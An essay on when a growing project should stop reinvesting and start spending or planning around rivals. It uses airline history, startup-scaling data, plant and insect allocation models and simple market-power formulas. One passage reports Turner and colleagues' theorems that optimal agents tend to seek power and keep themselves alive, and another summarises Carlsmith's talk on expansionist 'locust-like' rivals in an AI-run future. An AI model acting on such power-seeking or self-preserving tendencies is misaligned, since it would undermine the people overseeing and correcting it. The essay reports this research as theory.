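# When a small project should stop optimising for growth, and how to tell

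## The question and the two meanings of a small world

An agent much smaller than its surroundings can often plan as if it had no effect on them. A new shop in a large city can set its prices without considering how other shops will respond, and a few rabbits on an empty island can breed without running short of grass. At some larger size this stops working, because a rival notices the missing customers or the rabbits eat the grass faster than it grows back. Economists, ecologists and game theorists each have ways of finding that point. Decision theorists study the related problem of when people can trust a plan they made in advance.

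The American airline People Express went through both phases in about five years. Once the federal government stopped setting fares, the founder, Donald Burr, and his colleagues sought out the many people who wanted to fly but had never been able to afford it. Every seat on a route cost the same, according to Airways, apart from a slightly lower off-peak price. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that the airline made a tiny loss in its first year and a profit of $10 million by 1983, and that its shares, which opened at $8.50, at one stage came close to $26. Because its passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, the company presumably had little reason to study what the big carriers charged.

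By 1986 the big carriers had responded with many special offers. Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* describes the computerised reservation systems that made this possible, which linked the large airlines to at least 20,000 travel agents and let them sell discounted seats to people who booked early. People Express still had its two daily fares, sold few tickets in advance and often overbooked, and it had not yet put its schedule into American's and United's systems. Continental and others also cut fares to compete with Frontier, which People Express owned, and an analyst told Time that the competitors were "not going to let up". People Express lost $53 million in the first quarter of 1986 and at least as much in the second, and in June Burr began looking for buyers.

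The rivals' response was one cause among several. *The turbulence People Express flew into*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that analysts also blamed over-rapid expansion, late flights and other failures of customer service, and we can't tell from the case how much of the loss each cause explains. Still, the simple fares that had served the airline well in 1983 left it exposed in 1986, mainly because other airlines had changed what they were doing. When between those years should its managers have started to plan around its rivals, and what could they have looked at to know it was time?

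### Constantin's big worlds

Sarah Constantin's essay *Big-World Intuitions* collects six situations in which she thinks an agent can ignore its own effects. The standard advice to a startup in a large market is to serve its customers and not worry much about competitors. A small trader can buy when an asset costs less than it is worth to her and sell when it costs more, because her orders do not shift the price. Early in a game like chess, a player often does best by gathering things that will be useful in many later positions, such as well-placed pieces or territory. A species whose needs are far below what its environment can supply does best by having as many offspring as it can (ecologists call such a species r-selected, after their symbol for the rate of growth). Someone who expects to deal with the same people for years should be trustworthy and helpful every time, even when a betrayal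 would benefit them today. And a researcher on a technical problem that is far from solved can do good work and share it freely, without worrying much about the harm a solution might do.

Constantin argues that in each case the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent gains nothing by calculating how a particular act will change it, including how other people will respond. The agent does better to follow a rule that works well across many situations. She calls such moves "non-consequentialist", but she uses the word loosely, since a person who follows a rule because it usually turns out well is still judging by results. In a footnote she compares the idea to mean field theory, in which physicists treat one particle as moving against a fixed background made up of all the others, though she says she doesn't know the physics well enough to be sure of the analogy.

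Constantin's examples differ in what is big, though Constantin does not dwell on this. The startup and the trader are small compared with a market, so the number to watch is their share of it. The species is small compared with its food supply, so the number to watch is how far it is from the limit that supply sets. For the chess player and the person with long-standing acquaintances, it is how much of the game is left, though a circle of the same few people could also be called a small world. For the researcher, it is the distance to a solution. A project can run out of room on one of these measures while it still has plenty on another. A startup may hold 1 per cent of its market and have six weeks of cash left. It can keep ignoring its competitors, but it should not invest in growth that takes two years to pay off.

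Constantin contrasts her six cases with the chess endgame and with oligopoly, a market divided among a few large firms. In both, each player has to work out how the others will answer each possible move from the exact position they are in, and do so again whenever the position changes. Chess fits this contrast only roughly, because the opponent's replies can matter early in the game too. White can threaten checkmate on the third move, and Black can lose on the fourth by answering with a routine developing move. So being at an early stage is fairly weak evidence that an agent can safely ignore its opponent.

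Constantin relies on her intuitions nearly all the time, but they give her no guidance when she asks "what if we win too much and it's bad", or how she would arrange society if she had the power to. She defends them on the grounds that they still work when a person is mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes herself important, but goes on behaving decently and doing her job, has lost little. This defence does not work for those who underrate their own size, as People Express seems to have done. Constantin concedes that her usual ideas of what is healthy, prudent or ethical do not fit an agent that really is very powerful or very close to winning, and she finds this disquieting.

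In a comment on the essay, one reader asked whether anything in the framework helps a person "recognize when it's time to shift to small-world mode", or at least supplies some warning signs. The essay contains no answer to this question. The reader suspected that failing to notice the moment is the more common failure and the easier one to overlook.

### Terms

The fields that offer parts of an answer use different words for the same things. The table defines one set of terms and illustrates each with the same invented example, a woman who starts with one fishing boat on a lake and eventually wants to build a house.

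| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-focused strategy | Putting most gains back into the means of making further gains, instead of spending them on the final goal | She spends the season's profit on a second boat and leaves the house for later |
| Negligibility assumption | The assumption that one's own acts change the environment, including other people's conduct, too little to matter to the choice | She sets her nets as if her catch left the fish stock and the other crews' habits as they were |
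| Feedback | A change in the environment or in others' conduct that the agent's own acts cause and that alters its later results | Other crews see her catch and start going out before dawn, and her nets come up lighter |
| Share | The agent's size divided by the total that matters for the decision | She lands 2 of the 100 tonnes that all crews take from the lake each year, or 2 per cent |
| Limit | The largest size the environment can support; in ecology, the carrying capacity | The lake can keep ten boats in business year after year, and no more |
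| Horizon | The time left in which the agent can reinvest gains or use them | Her licence runs for five more seasons |
| Switch point | The moment at which spending on the final goal becomes better than further growth | A new boat takes two seasons to earn back its price, so with one season left she should put the money into the house |

In terms of relative size, a world is big if the negligibility assumption holds, and small if the assumption fails because the agent is large enough for feedback to matter.

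Share is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it depends on which total one divides by. The woman's two tonnes are 2 per cent of the lake's catch and a tiny part of the nation's. But if she sells all of it in a village that eats four tonnes a year, she supplies half the village, and the price there will probably fall when she brings in more. She is therefore still small for a decision about fish stocks, but not for one about how much to take to market.

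The growth-focused strategy and the negligibility assumption often go together, but they are separate choices. Constantin's trader makes the negligibility assumption but need not be growing anything. A very large firm can reinvest all its profits while watching every rival's prices. People Express could in principle have kept expanding and begun to set its fares with American and United in mind. If one of the two stops working for a project, the project can still keep the other.

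### Savage's small world

Decision theorists used the phrase "small world" long before Constantin's essay, with a different meaning. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which underlies much of the modern theory of choice under uncertainty. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an article by Savage's son, quotes the two opposing proverbs Savage used to explain the idea, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a person is in a small world if she can always look before she leaps, and in a large one if she must leave some bridges until she reaches them.

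A decision problem has states (the ways the world might turn out), acts (the person's options) and consequences (what each act leads to in each state). In a Savage small world, the person can list all the relevant states, acts and consequences and examine them in advance. In a Savage large world she cannot, and some choices have to wait until the situation arises. The economist Ken Binmore, in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), gives science as the obvious example of a large world, because nobody can guess today which possibilities scientists will later think worth considering.

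Savage's definition does not depend on the agent's size. A tourist who bets ten dollars on red at an American roulette table is in a big world in Constantin's sense of relative size, because her bet has no effect on the wheel and the casino will not change its odds in response. Her world is still small in Savage's sense. The wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 win her ten dollars and 20 lose it, so she can work out before the spin that the bet costs her about 53 cents on average. A firm that sells half the phones in a country is in a small world in Constantin's sense, because its price cuts provoke its rivals, but a large one in Savage's sense, because its managers cannot list the products that somebody may invent next year.

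Constantin's contrasting examples tend to hide the difference. A chess endgame with only a few pieces left is small in both senses, because every move changes what the opponent will do and computers have tabulated every position with up to seven pieces. An oligopoly modelled as a game also looks small in both senses, but a real one comes with no list of players, moves and payoffs. Binmore remarks that a game, in the game theorist's sense, counts as a small world in Savage's sense "almost by definition", presumably because whoever writes the game down has to specify all three.

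The two senses also give different reasons for relying on rules of thumb. An agent in a big world can skip the full calculation because its own effects would barely change the answer, while an agent in a Savage large world cannot complete the calculation at all. If an agent grows large while its world stays large in Savage's sense, it needs the calculation but still cannot complete it. This is close to the situation that Constantin says her intuitions do not fit.

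The phrase "small-world assumption" is therefore ambiguous. In Constantin's sense, someone who makes it assumes that her acts will produce feedback, and takes that feedback into account when she plans. In Savage's sense, she assumes that her list of possibilities is complete. A growing project may need to start assuming that rivals will react and, in the same year, stop assuming that its forecast covers everything that could happen. Both assumptions need to be tested, in different ways.

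The checks first cover how long growth remains worthwhile before the horizon arrives. They then cover what a project loses by ignoring its own effect, and how its returns fall as it nears its limit. The next checks cover people who react to the project, people who are all doing the same thing at once, and the harm that success could do. Savage's sense of "small world" follows, with a check on what the decision model leaves out. The last check is for an agent that cannot tell how large it is.

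## When growth is the right aim, and for how long

The advice to grow first and spend later depends on five conditions, and even a tiny project can fail one of them. The project must be able to reinvest its gains at a roughly constant rate of return, and it needs enough time for the returns to exceed the investment. What it accumulates must help with the final goal. The unit it is multiplying, whether a shop or a sales pitch, must already work, and each unit's direct effect must be good.

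### Where the conditions fail

A novelist with a bestseller can save her royalties, but she can't reinvest them to write the next book faster. More often, a project can reinvest its gains but earns less each time, because it took the best customers or sites first (a later section works through returns that fall with size). A project may also have too little time left to benefit from reinvesting. A tenant farmer with two years left on his lease should not plant walnut trees, because the lease will end before they bear nuts.

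The condition on direct effects comes from a commenter on Constantin's essay, who objected that an agent that can safely ignore its indirect effects still needs its direct effects to be positive. The commenter applied this to AI research, where one more small advance may not change how other researchers behave, but it still matters whether advances are good. Similarly, a workshop that sells 1 per cent of a country's lead paint has almost no influence on the paint market, but it harms children in the houses where people use its paint, and doubling its output would roughly double the harm.

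In Othello, a player can accumulate the wrong thing. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Every move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which turns the trapped discs to her colour. Beginners therefore tend to take as many discs as they can on every move. Strong players usually take few until late in the game, partly because the opponent can easily turn early discs back. A player with a great many discs also has few left to trap, so she has few moves while her opponent has plenty. When she runs out of safe moves she has to make a bad one, often one that lets the opponent into a corner, where nobody can trap a disc because no line continues past it. Early in the game, a player should gather available moves and discs that will stay hers. A campaign that wants to change a law can make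 the beginner's mistake by always adding as many names as it can to its mailing list.

Money looks safer than discs because it helps with almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They use a finite Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that lead from each state to others, and a reward for being in each state. They ask which actions are best under most possible reward functions, rather than under a particular one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) summarises their finding that optimal policies tend to keep options open and keep the agent alive.

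To see why, suppose an agent stands in a corridor with one room to its left and three to its right. It can walk either way without penalty and will stay for good in the room it picks. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it values most, going right is best with probability 3/4.

That figure depends on treating all the goals evenly. An agent that already knows it wants the left-hand room has no use for the other three. The setting also assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and that no rivals adapt to what it does, which is close to the negligibility assumption. The 2022 paper drops the requirement of optimal choice and extends the result to many other decision procedures, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. Even in the original setting, the tendency has exceptions. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*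 headed "Seeking POWER can be a detour" gives a case where one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on the paper's measure) but is not more likely to be optimal.

So the theorem gives a reason to gather general resources while the final goal is still vague. That reason is much weaker once the goal is clear, and the theorem doesn't provide a date for stopping.

### Multiplying something that does not work yet

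A company that loses two dollars on every order will lose more by taking more orders, unless its costs fall as it grows. Founders can miss this because early demand looks like proof that the business works. Saerom (Ronnie) Lee, a management professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that roughly this happened to the startup he ran as a student. His investors urged him to outpace his competitors, and the company spent its cash on expansion without a considered strategy until it failed.

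Lee and his colleague J. Daniel Kim later looked for the same pattern in a large sample in *When do startups scale?* (2024). Companies don't announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim took a startup's first job posting for a manager or a salesperson as the sign that it had stopped mainly testing its idea and begun committing resources to it. Their data covered 6.3 million postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. On average the firms began to scale after about four years. Those that did so within six to twelve months of their founding were 20 to 40 per cent more likely to fail. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 of the slower firms failed, roughly 36 to 42 in every 100 of the early ones would.

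Scaling early could in principle be worth the higher risk of failure. Lee and Kim describe a trade-off in which waiting gives competitors time to copy a startup (imitation risk), while hurrying may lock it into an idea that customers don't want (commitment risk). If imitation risk were larger, early scalers should be sold or listed on a stock market more often. Lee and Kim found no evidence that they are, and their further analyses suggest that commitment risk is larger. The early scalers also did less A/B testing, in which a firm shows different customers different versions of a product and compares the results. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup?*, the link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, which surprised the researchers because advocates of rapid scaling rely on platforms for their best examples.

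These associations could mislead in several ways. Founders who hire salespeople in their first year may differ from the rest in temperament, or in how much pressure their investors apply. A firm may also advertise for salespeople early because its product is not selling, in which case the weak product explains both the advertisement and the failure. A startup that posts its first sales job in year four must have survived until then, and the comparison has to allow for that. Job postings also miss some early hires, since some founders hire their first manager from among their friends.

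Lee allows exceptions. Early scaling may suit founders who want to profit from a trend and sell within a couple of years, or those in a market where only a monopolist can keep an advantage, though he doubts many businesses are like that. A wrong commitment also does less harm if the founder can undo it. IESE Insight's *Entrepreneurs* reports research by Liinus Hietaniemi and colleagues on how founders scale their teams, in which one important factor is whether a founder runs several startups. Such a founder can move staff between companies, and so can hire more boldly.

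I would not put much weight on the exact size of the difference, but the result fits the arithmetic of the loss-making orders. It suggests that, before asking how long to grow, a founder can check whether adding one more shop, customer or clinic at today's costs would leave the project better off.

### The reinvest-then-spend model

Suppose that it does, and that the other conditions hold. How long the growth should last then depends on the return and the horizon.

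Let a stock x yield r·x per year. At every moment the owner puts a fraction u of the yield back into the stock and spends the rest, so the stock grows at the rate u·r·x and she spends at the rate (1 − u)·r·x. She wants to maximise her total spending up to a final date T, when the stock will be worth nothing to her.

Take one unit of yield at time t. If she spends it, her total rises by 1. If she adds it to the stock and spends all the proceeds from then on, it brings in r per year for the T − t years that remain, so her total rises by r·(T − t). Adding it to the stock is better as long as r·(T − t) is greater than 1, which is true until

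t = T − 1/r.

The best plan is to reinvest everything until T − 1/r and then spend everything, where 1/r is the payback period, the time a new unit of stock takes to return what it cost. After that date, an extra unit cannot earn back its cost by T. Before it, an extra unit more than earns back its cost, and she might do even better by reinvesting some of the proceeds, which strengthens the case for growth.

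With r = 0.5 and T = 10, the payback period is two years and the switch point comes at year 8. By then the stock has grown to e⁴, or about 54.6 times its starting size. It yields half its size each year for the remaining two years, so total spending is also about 54.6 times the starting stock. An owner who spent all the yield from the start would have spent 0.5 × 10, or 5 times the starting stock.

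Switching at the wrong time costs different amounts in the two directions, as the table shows for the same r and T.

| Year of the switch | Total spending, as a multiple of the starting stock | Loss against the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 91% |
| 6 | 40.2 | 26% |
| 7 | 49.7 | 9% |
| 8 | 54.6 | none |
| 9 | 45.0 | 18% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

Switching a year late loses about twice as much as switching a year early, and switching two years late loses the whole total. An owner who is unsure of the date should presumably lean early. The same holds if she suspects she has overestimated her return. If r is really 0.25, the payback period is four years and she should switch at year 6, for a total of about 4.5. Waiting until year 8 would give her 3.7.

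When the time left, T, is shorter than 1/r, growth is never the right aim. If r is 0.5 a year and eighteen months remain, an owner who spends throughout gets 0.75 times her initial stock, while one who reinvests for the first six months gets about 0.64 times. The startup with six weeks of cash left is in this position.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the stock has no resale value. If the owner could sell it at T for half of what it cost, a new unit would need to earn back only the other half, and the switch would move to one year before the end. If she could sell it at full price, as with money in a savings account, she should let it grow until the last moment. The second is that a unit of spending is worth the same whenever it comes and however much she is already spending. In the model, the owner lives on nothing for eight years and then spends 27 times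 her original stock in each of the last two. Someone with living expenses every year would spread her spending out, and so would a charity whose most urgent cases can't wait.

### Plants, wasps and bees

Ecologists worked out this schedule for annual plants, which grow leaves and roots, set seed and die within a season. Leaves are the stock, because they make the material for more leaves, and seeds are the spending. Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, found that a plant with a season of known length gets the highest seed yield by putting everything into growth and then, at one moment, switching everything to seed. Plants that switch nearer to the best date leave more descendants, so natural selection could bring the timing close to the optimum.

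In Cohen's formula, the plant should switch from growth to seed one payback period before the end of the season, or later if it can break down some of its leaf material and turn it into seed. If each gram of leaf makes 0.2 grams of new material a day and leaves are half of the growing body, the body grows by 10 per cent a day and the payback period is ten days. If the plant can also recover 40 per cent of its leaf weight at the end, the switch comes two days later, eight days before the end. The resale value of the boat has the same effect.

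Growth rates in the wild change through the season. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* uses a version in which the return varies from day to day. The best time to flower is then when the remaining daily rates add up to 1. A project can use the same rule. If a firm expects its stock to return 40 per cent next year, 35 per cent the year after and 25 per cent in its last year, the rates add up to 1, so the firm has reached its switch point. A manager who looked only at this year's higher return would keep growing the firm for too long.

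George Oster and Stephen Macevicz applied the idea in 1976 to insects whose colonies last one year, such as many wasps and bumble bees. Workers are the stock, and the young queens and males that will found next year's colonies are the spending. In their model the colony should raise only workers until about one generation before the end of the season, and then only queens and males. Vincent and Pulliam (1980) were among those who extended the plant version, and the most consistent result of this work was an instantaneous switch. The switch is instantaneous because each unit of material produces the same amount of growth or of seed however much goes to each, so one use is always better than the other except at the moment when they are equal. *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the insect model, confirms that with decreasing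 returns a colony may do best by raising workers and queens together.

The evidence from real colonies is mixed. The thesis uses the model to explain the sudden switch in colonies of two wasps, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*. But biologists have seen gradual switches in other wasps, in bumble bees and in several small ground-nesting bees. One popular explanation for the gradual switches was that seasons vary in length, so a colony that starts raising some queens early will still produce some if autumn comes early.

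*Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) tests that explanation by adding random season lengths to Macevicz and Oster's model. Uncertainty moves the best switch earlier but leaves it sudden, unless the variation is extreme. For the bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg, a typical season has about 50 days of foraging, and weather and flowering records suggest that its length varies by at most 10 per cent. That is too little to explain the long changeover observed in the colonies, which may be due to falling returns or a conflict between the queen and her workers. In Cohen's plant model, by contrast, a random season makes the best transition gradual, and more so as the variance rises.

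The earlier switch is probably the more useful finding for someone running a project with an uncertain end date. Suppose r is 0.5 and the end is equally likely to come in year 9 or year 11. An owner who runs only one project and cares only about her average total should still switch at year 8. For a line of plants, results multiply from season to season, so one very bad result does lasting damage, and the best single switch comes at about year 7.6.

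More recent models are more realistic and no longer have the plant switch abruptly from growth to reproduction. *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants* (McMorris and Ledder, 2025) models a plant that gets carbon through its shoots and nutrients through its roots. The plant first corrects any shortage of either resource, then grows shoots and roots in balance, then shoots and fruit together, and finally only fruit. The third phase answers a standing criticism of the older models, that real plants do not separate growth from reproduction so sharply. The fruit-only phase remains for the same reason as in the simple model, because a new shoot grown close enough to the end of the season has no time to return the resources used to grow it.

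### Turnpikes

Economists reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), by Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, considers a planner who wants an economy to have as much as possible of a particular mix of goods at a set future date. The economy can grow fastest when it holds its goods in certain proportions, which are usually neither the ones it starts with nor the ones the planner wants. If the date is far off, the planner should first steer towards the fastest-growing mix, stay close to it for most of the time, and turn towards the desired mix near the end. The book compares the planner to a driver, who should take the turnpike on a long journey even if it is out of her way, but stay on local roads for a short trip.

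Roy Radner proved a general version in 1961. In the cases his theorem covers, the best plan spends no more than a fixed amount of time far from the fastest-growing path, however long the horizon. Likewise, in the reinvest-then-spend model with r = 0.5, the spending phase lasts two years whether T is 10 or 100, and all the extra time goes into growth.

This gives some support to the view that people can work out their final aims later. Two planners who want different things at the end should act almost identically through the long middle stretch, so a mistake about the goal does little harm then. But they need to know roughly when the end will come, so that they can settle their aims before it is too late to act on them.

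### When there is no end date

The switch point T − 1/r moves later as T grows, and if T is infinite, it never arrives. At every moment the owner then has a good reason to reinvest, and if she always does, she never spends anything.

The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the problem in *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983) with an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves forever. On any day, he would do better to wait, because the wine will be better tomorrow. But if he always waits, he never drinks it, which is worse than opening it on any day. There is no best day, so he can't follow the instruction to choose the best option.

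A constant risk that the owner dies or the cellar is destroyed produces a stopping date only if the gains also slow down. Suppose the stock in the model yields 50 per cent a year and has a constant 10 per cent yearly risk of total loss. The owner can expect ten more years, which is longer than her two-year payback period, so she should reinvest. If the stock survives until next year, she can again expect ten more years, and the same reasoning applies. Now suppose a wine starts at 10 points of quality and gains one point each year, with a 5 per cent yearly risk that the cellar floods. Each extra point is a smaller proportional gain than the last, and after about ten years it no longer makes up for the risk. Discounting the future out of impatience also produces a stopping date only if the gains slow down.

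Another response is to take an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Pollock came to hold a similar view, that a rational agent adopts a good plan and replaces it if a better one turns up. The threshold for "good enough" has to be somewhat arbitrary, because the owner could always have done better by setting it a little higher. It is easier to defend if quality has a ceiling. Once the wine scores 99 out of 100, waiting can add at most one point, and the owner may reasonably not care about that.

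The owner can also fix a date in advance and bind himself to it. Choosing the date at random does not avoid the difficulty, since the same lottery with every date moved a year later would be better. But even a poor date is better than never, which is the worst result, so fixing one seems to me the most useful response for a practical project. A foundation that writes a closing date into its charter has supplied the missing T, and its trustees can work backwards from it.

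A fixed date is harder to keep when rivals are growing too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, imagining a distant future where AI systems do nearly all the work and different groups compete for resources across space. He starts from Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for anyone else. As on the turnpike, they follow the same path as their rivals while gathering resources, and differ only at the end, in what they use those resources for.

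Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants to expand and consume for its own sake. With no final goal to save resources for, it might burn a whole galaxy's worth to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both could gain from an agreement. A locust-like rival would not want one. Carlsmith does not say so, but this implies that a group facing lasting competition of this sort might never be able to safely stop growing and spend its resources on what it values.

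How serious this is depends on whether a group that falls behind can keep what it has. Take two groups with equal stocks that return 50 per cent a year, where one spends a tenth of its yield on its own values and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years the group that spends holds about 27 per cent of the combined stock, and after 50 years less than 8 per cent. It is still far richer than when it began, and can go on spending if it can defend its stock. But if the larger group can take that stock, the smaller one loses everything because it spent. One commenter on the talk put the chance that space conflict would favour the defender at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that unrestrained locusts would destroy around a fifth of the expected value of the future. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, and he worries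 about how much power somebody would need to enforce them.

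## How much is lost by ignoring your own effect

In the reinvest-then-spend model, the yearly return stayed at 50 per cent however large the stock became. Real sellers tend to push their own prices down as they grow. A seller who ignores this effect is wrong from her first sale, but the mistake costs her almost nothing while she is small. She can estimate the loss at any size once she has decided what to measure her size against.

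### Small compared with what?

A firm that sells appointment software to vets could make 0.01 per cent of all software sales and 40 per cent of the sales in its niche. Which figure matters for its prices depends on what vets would do if the software became more expensive. If they would stay and pay, the niche is the relevant market and the 40 per cent figure matters. If they would switch to the programs that dentists and hairdressers use, the firm is a small seller in a much larger market.

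Competition authorities use a formal version of this question, the hypothetical monopolist test, which American officials adopted in 1982. An official starts with a narrow group of products, imagines that one company sold all of them, and estimates whether it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, usually of 5 per cent. If the rise would lose money because too many buyers would leave, the group is too narrow, so she adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. The market is the first group for which the rise would be profitable.

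Suppose every supplier of software to vets charges $100 a month and spends $40 a month serving each customer. A 5 per cent price rise would lift the margin from $60 to $65, so a single owner of all the suppliers would gain if she kept more than 60/65, or about 92 per cent, of her customers. If only 3 per cent of vets would leave, software for vets is a market of its own, and the firm has 40 per cent of it. If 20 per cent would leave for general appointment software, that software belongs in the market too, and the firm's share is much smaller.

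The test gives rough answers. Jacobson, in *Market Mayhem*, a history of the American guidelines, writes that market definition is "never even close to precise", but he credits the test with keeping the method consistent for decades. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, worries that the latest guidelines may weaken enforcement by giving the test a smaller role.

The test can also mislead when prices are already high. In 1956 the US Supreme Court considered whether the chemical company du Pont had a monopoly. Du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the country, but cellophane was less than a fifth of all flexible wrapping. The court treated all flexible wrapping as the market because buyers could switch to other kinds, so du Pont won. Critics replied that buyers were so ready to switch only because du Pont had already raised its price as far as it could.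 Likewise, a firm whose customers say they would leave if it charged any more may still have few real competitors, because its price may already be very high.

One commenter on Constantin's essay suggested that the size of the world matters less than how easily an agent can reach and affect others in it. The commenter, who admitted to knowing almost nothing about Go, guessed that this makes it hard to ignore the opponent there despite the large board. The idea fits trade better. A bakery with 1 per cent of a county's bread sales may be the only one that people in its village can walk to. A passenger flying from Newark to Buffalo has no use for a cheap flight to Florida, so the relevant market for People Express was probably the route, where it could be a large seller while still a small airline nationally.

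### What the assumption costs

Suppose a beekeeper sells honey at a weekly market. Without her jars the price would be $12, and each jar she brings lowers it by 1 cent. Her first jar costs almost nothing to produce, and each additional jar costs 2 cents more than the one before because she has to use more distant hives. The other sellers bring the same amount whatever she does (a later section drops this assumption).

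The price is A − b·q when she brings q jars. Her total cost is k·q²/2, so one more jar costs her about k·q. Here A is 12, b is 0.01 and k is 0.02.

If she ignores her effect on the price, she adds jars until the next one would cost as much as the going price. That happens when k·q = A − b·q, so she brings

q = A/(b + k) = 12/0.03 = 400 jars.

But each extra jar also takes a cent off the price of all the others she sells. Her profit is (A − b·q)·q − k·q²/2, which is highest at

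q = A/(2b + k) = 12/0.04 = 300 jars.

With 300 jars the price is $9. She takes $2,700, spends $900 and keeps $1,800. With 400 jars the price is $8. She takes $3,200, spends $1,600 and keeps $1,600, so ignoring her own effect costs her a ninth of the best profit.

Let s be the fraction by which her own sales lower the price when she ignores her effect. In this case they lower it from $12 to $8, so s is a third. In general

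s = b/(b + k).

Dividing the two quantities shows that she brings 1 + s times the best amount. Dividing her profit by the best profit gives k·(2b + k)/(b + k)², which equals 1 − s², so she loses a fraction s² of the best profit.

| s, the fraction by which her sales lower the price | How far she exceeds the best amount | Part of the best profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
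| 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The loss is tiny at first because a profit curve is almost flat near its peak. The beekeeper's 301st jar reduces her profit by only 2 cents, since the price she gets for it nearly covers its cost and the small drop in the price of the others. Each further jar reduces her profit by more than the one before, and the 400th reduces it by almost $4. Doubling s therefore quadruples the loss. This may be partly why growing firms notice the problem late. When s rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the seller loses about another 1 per cent of her best profit, which she could easily put down to a bad week. When it rises from 30 to 50 per cent, she loses another 16 per cent.

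The beekeeper can estimate s by staying at home for a week and asking a friend to note the price. She should do this more than once, because the weather also affects the price and regular customers who still have honey may not miss her the first time.

The exact formula assumes a straight demand line and steadily rising costs, and two features of a real business can make the loss much larger. One is a fixed cost. If the beekeeper pays $1,500 a week for her stall, her weekly profit is at most $300, and it falls to $100 if she ignores her own effect. She still loses $200, as before, but that is now two-thirds of her profit. A project with thin margins should therefore start accounting for its own effect at a lower s.

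The other is a cost per unit that does not rise with output. As k falls towards zero, s approaches 1. If a seller can produce any number of units at the same cost and ignores her effect on the price, she will expand until the price has fallen to that cost and her profit is gone. Many small sellers can safely ignore their effect only because something else, such as a shortage of land or staff, keeps them small. A software firm that can add customers almost for free has less of this protection.

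The formula covers only the seller's own profit. When the beekeeper brings 400 jars instead of 300, buyers pay and the other sellers receive a dollar less per jar, but s² includes neither effect.

### From share to markup

Few sellers know b and k, but many know their rough market share. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled how firms behave if each chooses its output while taking the others' output as given. His model gives a simple rule that uses market share and the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent.

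Suppose a firm with 20 per cent of a market raises its output by 1 per cent. Total output then rises by 0.2 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the price has to fall by 0.1 per cent before buyers will take the extra. The firm sells 1 per cent more but earns 0.1 per cent less on everything, so it keeps only nine-tenths of the value of the extra sales. It should stop expanding when another unit costs nine-tenths of the price. The gap between the price and the cost of one more unit, as a fraction of the price, is the markup, and in general

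markup = share/elasticity.

If the product sells for $10, this firm should stop expanding when another unit costs $9 to make. A firm with 2 per cent of the same market should stop at $9.90, close to the $10 at which it would stop if it ignored its effect on the price.

In the beekeeper's market, the markup at the best amount is exactly s. If the other sellers also bring 300 jars between them, she has half the market and the elasticity there is 1.5, so s is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or a third. This agrees with her costs, since the price is $9 and one more jar would cost $6, a difference of a third of the price. A firm that knows its share and the elasticity can therefore divide one by the other to estimate s, then square the result to estimate its loss.

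Market share is a poor guide to the loss unless you also know the elasticity. With 20 per cent of the market and an elasticity of 2, s is 10 per cent and the loss is about 1 per cent. If buyers have few alternatives and the elasticity is 0.5, the same share gives an s of 40 per cent and a loss of about 16 per cent. Julien and Tricou (2006) reach a similar conclusion for whole economies, where market power depends on people's preferences as well as on how many people there are.

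### What theorists have proved about large crowds

Economists call someone who ignores her own effect on the price a price-taker. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) studied how much a person gives up by being a price-taker, without assuming linearity. In their model, consumers announce what they would trade at each price, and a consumer can lie to move the price in her favour. She can generally gain something by lying, but the most that any one person can gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy either grows by adding exact copies of everyone in it or approaches an economy where a small change in demand can't make the equilibrium price jump.

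The conditions matter because having many traders does not always make each one's effect small. If a market is balanced between a high price and a low one, a single trader may be able to tip it from one to the other, however many others there are.

*Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* (Rustichini, 1990) gives a speed, which the result above does not. Its market has m buyers and m sellers, each trader privately knows what the good is worth to her, and the price balances the demand and supply they report. In every equilibrium where similar traders behave alike, a trader misstates her demand or supply by at most a constant times 1/m, and the resulting influence is at most a constant times 1/m². With ten times as many traders, the limit on misstatement falls tenfold and the limit on influence falls a hundredfold. The beekeeper's model has the same pattern. With n equal sellers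 and an elasticity of 1, s is 1/n, so a seller who ignores her effect loses about 1 per cent of her best profit when there are 10 sellers and 0.01 per cent when there are 100.

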